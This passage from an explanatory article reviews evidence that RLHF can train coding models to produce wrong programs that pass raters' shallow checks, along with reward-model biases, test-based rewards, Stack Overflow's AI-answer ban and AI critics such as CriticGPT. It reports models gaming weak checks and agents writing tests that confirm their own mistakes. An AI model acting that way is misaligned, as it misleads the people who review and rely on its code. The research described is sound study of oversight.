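Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes wrong programs harder for people to recognise. They used Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. The problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

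The raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, could run it on their own inputs, and earned more for correct decisions. The researchers chose 250 problems and had the raters judge programs the model wrote before and after training. Raters didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

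| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after the model was trained, but the share of correct programs barely rose. The second row of the table covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes with the trained model's programs (p = 0.049), although they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

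The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming experiment. Raters in a pilot study had usually tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different raters (0.63).

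Training on two easy tests weeds out programs that fail easy tests, so the wrong programs that remain are more likely to pass raters' simple checks. Raters could approve more of them for that reason alone. The experiment is good evidence that training on shallow checks can make errors harder to catch. It doesn't show that polished language persuades raters, because they judged code, not written explanations.

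Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for programs that passed all the tests for a problem. Its programs were correct more often, and raters' approval of wrong ones rose much less than with the two-test reward.

### Criticism and a partial replication

The same paper's experiments in which a model answered questions about long stories had more serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that the model received only the beginning of each story during training. In about 87 percent of cases, according to a check with GPT-4o, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

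Chandna and colleagues first reran one of the two story experiments largely as it was, and accuracy fell slightly during training, as in the original. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the part with human raters.

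This replication suggests that RLHF can improve accuracy when the model has the information it needs. It doesn't settle what happened in the programming experiment, which had milder flaws. Its training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that was harder to check. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model without these limits. In a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

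Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that cutting off long inputs is common in training. They said they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to read long texts. They stood by their claim that the experiments show unintended deception, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

No one appears to have repeated the programming experiment with human raters. Its figures come from ten people and one small model, so they can't show how large the effect is in current chatbots.

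### Style bias in newer reward models

Reward models can learn to favour longer answers because length helps predict which answers raters choose. Longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in training data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes.

Some developers have tried to remove this bias, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model scored a wrong answer and a correct one. The correct answer was either about the same length as the wrong one or nearly three times as long. An older model was more likely to favour the correct answer when it was long, while several newer models were less likely to. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to reduce the preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

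The models were more consistent in favouring confident answers. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers to factual and reasoning questions. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. Adding it to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in picking them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6 percent.

Training on such scores would discourage a chatbot from expressing doubt, even when doubt would help readers. This could be one reason ChatGPT's answers in the Purdue audit used fewer tentative words than the human answers. But the audit didn't test a version of ChatGPT from before RLHF, so it can't show where the style came from.

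Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five other reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style. On average, the models picked the better answer 52.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then edited the part of each model that calculates the final reward to reduce the influence of features such as length and confidence, which raised the average to 60.8 percent. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting one bias can lead training to exploit another.

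These ten reward models are all public and fairly small, and the ones companies use for their main chatbots may be better. The tests also weren't specifically about programming. But on the coding chats Mittal and colleagues analysed, two small reward models matched the user's choice only 52 and 53 percent of the time.

### Training against tests

Code is easier to check than most other text because a computer can run it and test the result. Developers now also train coding models with rewards for passing tests, which don't depend on a rater's opinion. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, call training on such checkable rewards a standard stage for coding agents. In the simplest form, which *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes, a model gets a reward of 1 if its change to a program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

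Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks, used a reward with partial credit. For changes to existing projects, one set of tests checked the new behaviour, and another checked that the rest of the program still worked:

- If all the tests of existing behaviour pass, the reward is the share of new tests that pass.
- If any test of existing behaviour fails, the reward is 0.

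A change that passes 3 of 12 new tests earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks something else earns nothing. The model can't see the new tests, so it can't write code just to satisfy them. After training on 1,700 tasks, the open model Kimi K2.7 Code scored higher on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. On DeepSWE, where the tasks involve adding new features to real projects, it solved 43.4 percent, up from 31.0 percent.

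In the worked example, a thorough set of tests would be like a rater who notices nearly every error, so *d* would be close to 1 and (1 − *d*) × *s* close to zero, however attractive the wrong answer looks. Developers can reward good reasoning or readable code without losing this protection. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that awards points for reasoning only after the code has passed its tests, so good reasoning can't make up for a failed test.

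### Explanations, untested inputs and security

Tests check the code but not the explanation that comes with it. If a model writes a safe database query but gives the wrong reason why it is safe, the query passes every test and the model earns the full reward.

Developers therefore need another way to score explanations. Masud and colleagues found that methods for training models to describe code typically reward similarity to a reference text. This reward measures shared wording more directly than accuracy.

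The Chinese company DeepSeek took another approach, described in its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It used tests and simple rules for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with a language model that judges answers against written criteria, which reduced the number of human ratings it needed. Written criteria can favour long answers too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that required the answer to include something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria.

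Even when the reward for code is based on tests, it can go to incorrect programs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a model's code can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites two studies that found this problem in widely used benchmarks. In one, additional tests exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. The other documented changes to real projects that passed the tests but were incorrect.

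*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL* replaces the tests with a program that checks whether code meets a formal specification for every possible input. With this reward, models wrote verified code for 93.5 percent of new problems on one benchmark, up from 66.1 percent. But someone has to write the specification, and the proof covers only the requirements it includes.

Security is especially easy to leave out, because ordinary tests rarely include attacks. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on 186 Python tasks with separate tests for function and security. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met the functional standard on 81.9 percent of the tasks but the security standard on only 20.8 percent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 68.8 and 20.3 percent. These results show that a model can do well on functional tests and still write insecure code,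 though they don't prove that training on such tests caused the gap.

Security can be part of the reward if developers find a reliable way to measure it. Le and colleagues built FALCON, a system in which a language model writes attacks on a program. The system runs the attacks and examines what the program did. Two small coding models trained with FALCON produced code that was both working and secure more often than models trained with two other security rewards. One came from a tool that scans code for known patterns, and the other from a model that had learned to score security.

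A related experiment, which involved no training, shows that a judge that only reads the code can be misleading. GPT-5.4 mini revised its programs over five rounds, using feedback on their security. When the feedback came from a language model that read the code without running it, the share of programs that this judge rated secure rose by 16.0 percentage points, but the share that passed hidden tests of function and security didn't rise. With feedback from FALCON, the share it rated secure rose by 33.3 points, and the share that passed the hidden tests rose by 25.2.

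## Who catches the errors: moderators, code reviewers and AI critics

If the first reader of an answer on a public website misses an error, another user or a moderator may still catch it. In a company, a test, a scanning tool, a colleague or a second AI model may catch it.

### Why Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. They said the answers were often wrong, usually looked as if they might be right, and took almost no effort to produce.

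For *AI Didn’t Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) read 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They describe many newcomers posting chatbot answers to earn reputation points quickly, often with little checking. Some of the answers were correct, but contributors found chatbot answers too unreliable to leave in place.

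DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* summarises further reasons from the site's help page: readers expect answers from people, AI can't reliably cite its sources, and anyone who wants an AI's answer can easily get one elsewhere.

The ban depends on who wrote an answer, not on whether it is right. This is crude because it also removes correct answers, but it saves moderators a great deal of checking. The Purdue researchers took about 25 minutes to label one ChatGPT answer. At that rate, someone who pastes in an answer every five minutes creates five hours of checking in one hour. A moderator doesn't need to label every sentence, but even a much quicker check takes longer than pasting.

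Stack Overflow normally spreads the work of catching bad answers over many people. Users with enough reputation can vote on posts, edit them and report bad ones to moderators, and those with more reputation can join others in closing or deleting them. A small number of elected moderators handle the difficult cases. This system developed around people who wrote their own answers, which limited how many bad ones a single person could post.

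### Detecting AI answers

On 29 May 2023 the company that runs the site privately told moderators to stop suspending people for posting AI-generated answers. It published a shorter version of these instructions the next day and the full text on Meta Stack Exchange two months later.

The company mainly argued that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text, didn't work. When its staff tried several on posts from before ChatGPT's release, the detectors attributed 32 percent of the posts to ChatGPT, with a margin of error of 6 points. If moderators acted when either of two detectors flagged a post, they could wrongly suspect about 50 percent of human posts. If they waited for more than one detector to agree, they would still wrongly suspect about 12 percent.

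The company then wrote that half of the posts flagged by the "either detector" method could be human. That doesn't follow, because the 50 percent is a share of human posts, not of flagged posts. The share of flagged posts that are human also depends on the base rate of AI posts. Suppose a single detector flags 32 percent of human posts and 90 percent of AI posts (the second figure is invented), and it examines 1,000 posts:

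| Posts that an AI wrote | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flagged posts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 304 | 87% |
| 50% | 450 | 160 | 26% |
| 90% | 810 | 32 | 4% |

A detector like this would be useless for scanning the whole site, where most posts come from people. Using it only to check posts that already look suspicious would do less damage, although it would still flag some innocent users.

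Moderators may not have relied much on detectors. One contributor to Meta Server Fault (2023), a sister site's forum, wrote that Stack Overflow's moderators had not used detectors as a primary factor, and that most or all had not used them at all. If so, the 32 percent doesn't measure the moderators' mistakes. The company gave no error rate for the moderators' own judgment.

The company gave figures on who received suspensions. Users in Pakistan got 3.6 times as many for AI use as their share of activity would suggest, and users in the United States got 0.6 times as many. The company suspected a bias against non-native English speakers. AI detectors misjudge their writing especially often. A user replied that ChatGPT might simply be more popular in some countries. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because nobody knew how many people in each country were really posting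 AI answers.

Under the new instructions, the only acceptable evidence of AI use was an admission by the poster. Text that had obviously come from ChatGPT, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people for posting a flood of poor answers, but only because of the quality, which meant moderators had to recognise that the answers were poor. In a later discussion on Meta Stack Exchange, a moderator of Super User, a sister site about computers, said he hadn't been able to judge whether a few AI answers were correct.

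### The 2023 strike and the rules since

On 5 June 2023 moderators and users across the network went on strike. Moderators stopped removing bad posts, and many users stopped asking, answering and voting. Volunteers also switched off the system they had built to find spam, and more spam stayed up. In a statement quoted in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the moderators warned that AI answers passed off as human ones could eventually make the sites worthless.

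AI was the immediate cause of the strike, but Wu and colleagues also trace it to years of mistrust over events such as the company's abrupt dismissal of a well-known moderator in 2019. One former moderator thought the same dispute would not have led to a strike in 2015. The researchers found some of their interviewees through an online group moderators had set up during the strike, so strikers' views may be over-represented.

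The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. The company withdrew its instructions, apologised, and adopted an interim rule, which it announced on Meta Stack Exchange. Moderators could again act against a suspected AI answer if it had one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones. They didn't have to report the signs each time, but had to be able to name them if the company asked. At the moderators' request, the list of signs is secret, because people who knew it could edit their answers to avoid detection. Outsiders therefore can't test how often the signs are wrong.

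The company later tried a banner reminding users that the site didn't allow AI-generated answers. Stack Exchange (2024) reported in February that users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated when the banner was on, while the rate at which questions got answers did not change significantly. Fewer people may have posted AI answers, or those who did may have disguised them better.

The ban outlasted the strike and was still in force when DevClass reported that the wider Stack Exchange network was itself experimenting with AI answers.

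### What a second reader adds

None of these rules apply to a private chat, where the person who asked is usually the only reader. On a public page, each additional reader might catch a mistake. The Purdue participants missed errors 39 percent of the time. If five readers each independently missed an error at that rate, all five would miss it less than 1 percent of the time (0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009).

That calculation is too optimistic for errors that nearly everyone misses. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw the wrong assertion about shared list elements recognised it as wrong. Ten independent readers would all miss an error like that about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A mistake can also stay in place after a reader reports it, as the outdated Python code on Stack Overflow did for almost four years.

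Public checking also needs people to ask and answer in public. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these figures from the network's own database:

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

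The monthly number of questions had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots didn't cause the whole decline. The real drop may be larger, because the database leaves out deleted questions and users have had more time to delete old ones.

The people best able to correct others may be leaving too. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that disagree about who left. One found the decline mainly among new users, and the other found it mainly among heavy users.

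In October 2026 Stack Overflow's head of community rejected predictions of the site's death, arguing that people now reach its knowledge in other ways (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). Chatbots can still draw on the site's old answers, but a chatbot user who finds that one of them no longer works has little reason to report it on the site.

Most programmers can compare a chatbot's answers with other sources they use. In a survey that Stack Overflow published in March 2026, only 1 percent of respondents used AI alone. More than half also used technical documentation, and half also used Stack Overflow. But the survey doesn't show how often they check a chatbot's answer against these sources, and a programmer who sees nothing wrong with an answer may not check it.

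### OpenAI tests AI critics

Companies have to pay a second person to check code, so developers have tried giving the job to AI. In an early experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to act as an AI critic, finding faults in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI wanted it mainly to help the people whose ratings train ChatGPT, because raters who miss errors end up rewarding code that contains them.

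The researchers needed programs with known errors, so they paid contractors to create some:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python, and inserted a subtle bug.
2. The contractor wrote a description of the bug, as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor ran an existing AI critic on the program three times to check that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this.
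4. AI critics and other contractors reviewed the program without knowing about the bug.
5. Contractors who had the description of the bug rated each review from 1 to 7 on several points, such as whether it had caught the bug. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the review.

The human reviewers came from the same group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals.

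Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Raters also preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time.

McAleese and colleagues examined the human reviews and found that people working alone missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the libraries a program used, and some bugs were very hard to find. The experiment compared the critics with the reviewers OpenAI actually used, and the researchers accept that better ones surely exist.

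One example in the paper uses the `/safedir` task from the Stanford experiment. ChatGPT's code checked whether a path started with the name of the permitted directory, as one Stanford participant's code did. Links and similarly named directories could defeat this check, as CriticGPT wrote in a comment that suggested `commonpath` instead. A participant who had this comment would at least have known what to test.

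Inserted bugs may not resemble the ones a model makes, so the researchers also used programs with natural errors that a human rater had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews of these programs to human ones 63 percent of the time. The lead was smaller partly because of how the researchers chose the programs, since an error that one person has already found is likely to be easier for another to find. The inserted bugs were likely harder to find, because contractors had deliberately hidden them.

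### False alarms

AI critics also reported nonexistent bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate quite high. A reviewer who investigates many imaginary problems loses time and may start to ignore the real ones.

The two kinds of result were linked. The more faults a critic listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. To control the balance, the researchers had the system try out 28 critiques of each program and pick the one with the highest total:

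total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

In an invented example, one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the system picks the first. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so it picks the second. The best setting depends on how much more harm a missed bug does than a false alarm. A team that writes software for a bank might accept more false alarms than a student doing homework.

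In some reviews, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, change or delete them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. Their reviews were also much more complete than those of people working without help.

CriticGPT also found errors in answers that human raters had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique beside it. In 24 percent of these cases, the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6 percent of the time.

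The gap between 24 and 6 percent overstates what the critic added, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic objected to. If it had objected to half of all the answers, for instance, it would have found serious problems in 12 percent of them. People may also agree with a false critique. Most of these answers weren't code, which suggests that a critic trained on programs can also be useful outside programming.

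OpenAI didn't test whether critics lead to a better chatbot, because training versions with and without them would have cost too much. If critics have their own consistent blind spots, training could reward answers that exploit those rather than human blind spots. The programs were short and mostly self-contained, and the researchers didn't investigate bugs that depend on several distant parts of a program, which can be the hardest to find.

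### What AI reviewers still miss

CriticGPT is now outdated. Current AI agents can open a whole project and run its tests, so they can find faults that CriticGPT could not. But security experiments from 2026 show that a review can still catch one flaw and miss another in the same program. When researchers asked Copilot to review finished code, it fixed nearly every outdated encryption setting but never mentioned the missing random value in the Gmail programs.

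Whether the reviewer runs the code also matters. In the FALCON experiment, programs did better on hidden tests after feedback from real attacks, but not after feedback from a model that only read the code. A model that only reads code may accept plausible but incorrect code as readily as a human reader does.

False alarms probably remain a problem too. In Leith's record of a project written by Claude models, about one in ten of Claude's claims about what caused a problem was wrong. A reviewer's comments are largely claims of this kind, but Claude was mostly writing code in that project, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often an AI reviewer would be wrong.

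### Tests, static analysis and human review

Software teams rarely depend on one check. They usually write tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many also use static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it. A colleague may then review each change before it becomes part of the program.

Each check is good at different mistakes, as the search box on the blog shows. Its job was to list an author's published posts, newest first:

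| Mistake | Tests | Static analysis | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `fetch_all()`, which doesn't exist | Catch it whenever they run that line | Catches it if the tool knows what functions the database library has | May miss it, since the name looks right |
| Lists the oldest post first | Catch it if they check the order of two or more posts | Misses it, because the code is valid | Catches it if the reviewer compares the code with the request |
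| Allows SQL injection | Catch it only if they try an attack | Usually catches it | Catches it if the reviewer knows the danger |
| Has correct code but a wrong explanation | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer knows how placeholders work |

To find the SQL injection, a static analysis tool marks the text from the search box as untrusted, because any visitor can type anything there. It follows that text through the program, including when the code copies it into another variable or joins it to other text. The tool gives a warning if the text reaches the database as part of the command, but not if the text is passed separately through a placeholder. This method doesn't require a sample attack, and it covers lines that the tests may never run.

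But a general tool has no information about what the program is for, so it can't flag a blog that fails to show its newest posts first. It would also have trouble detecting the flaw that one of the 15 professional engineers found, which let anyone change another user's profile by sending a different user number. The code was valid and the database query could have been safe, so finding the flaw required knowing that users should be able to change only their own profiles. A test could then check that rule by logging in as one user and trying to change another's profile.

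Tests have the same weakness if their author misunderstood the task. Suppose an AI misunderstands the task and writes code that lists the blog's oldest post first, then writes a test that expects that order. The test passes, and a colleague who sees a row of passed tests may review the code less carefully. The same tool often writes both the code and the tests. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 69 percent of respondents used AI to write code in areas they knew well, and 58 percent used it to write or improve tests.

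### When AI reviews AI's code

Some teams also use AI to review code. In a 2026 survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, 47 percent said that AI agents review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

The survey's sponsor sells code review tools and benefits if readers conclude that reviewing is a problem. The 47 percent doesn't mean that nobody else looks at the code, since a person may review it after the AI. The other 74 percent may include many people who were fairly confident. With 377 respondents, the margin of error would be about 5 points even if they were a random sample of the industry.

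Whether an AI should review its own work depends on how many of its own mistakes it would miss as a reviewer. In an invented example, AI-written changes contain 100 errors, of which the tests catch 50 and a reviewer would catch 70. If the two checks are unrelated, the reviewer catches 35 of the 50 errors that the tests missed, and 15 remain. If the reviewer catches every error that the tests catch and only 20 others, 30 remain. If the reviewer catches all 50 errors that the tests missed, none remain. An agent that reviews its own code and writes its own tests is more likely to be in the second situation, where the checks catch the same errors, because one misunderstanding can affect the code, the tests and the review.

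An AI's review of its own code can still be useful. CriticGPT found errors in ChatGPT's code even though both started from the same model. Looking for faults is a different task from writing the program, and an agent can run tests or scanners that provide new information. A person can add knowledge that neither model had, such as what the customer wanted, but only by reading the change. AI can write changes faster than people can read them, so a team that insists on full human review may have to accept fewer changes.

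### Distrust and checking

Programmers use AI much more than they trust it. According to Ardan Labs, 83 percent of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used at least one AI tool at work, and 73 percent of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. Only 6.6 percent trusted AI output for many tasks, including important work decisions.

The previous year's survey of more than 49,000 respondents asked about trust differently. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33 percent trusted it, and only 3 percent trusted it highly. Stack Overflow's analysis also gave a lower trust figure of 29 percent, down from 40 percent in earlier years. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarized the results as rising use and falling trust.

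The 33 and 6.6 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show how much trust changed in a year. Someone can think that AI is usually accurate and still not want to base an important decision on it. Our World in Data notes that the 2026 questionnaire also reworded the question about AI use and no longer asked people whether they were developers by profession.

The respondents' complaints fit their distrust. In 2025, 66 percent were bothered by AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45 percent said that debugging AI-written code took more time. These complaints reflect only the errors that respondents eventually noticed.

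Someone can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular wrong answer, because distrust doesn't show where the mistake is. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and three people decide which to use:

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Is suspicious and rejects half at random | 40 | 10 | 20% |
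| Runs a test that exposes half of the wrong answers | 80 | 10 | 11% |

The suspicious reader uses fewer wrong answers only because they use fewer answers overall. Each answer they accept is as likely to be wrong as before, and they also reject 40 good ones. The reader who runs a test avoids just as many mistakes and loses only the time the test takes.

In the earlier experiments, knowing that the AI might be wrong wasn't enough for people to catch its errors either. Programmers who had to judge each assertion caught only 49 percent of the wrong ones, and the marketing and sales professionals missed many serious flaws despite repeated warnings.

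Distrusting a chatbot's answer helps if it leads the programmer to do a check that could expose the mistake. But a programmer who has never heard of SQL injection probably won't test for it, however little they trust the chatbot. A static analysis tool with a rule for SQL injection applies it whether or not the programmer is suspicious.
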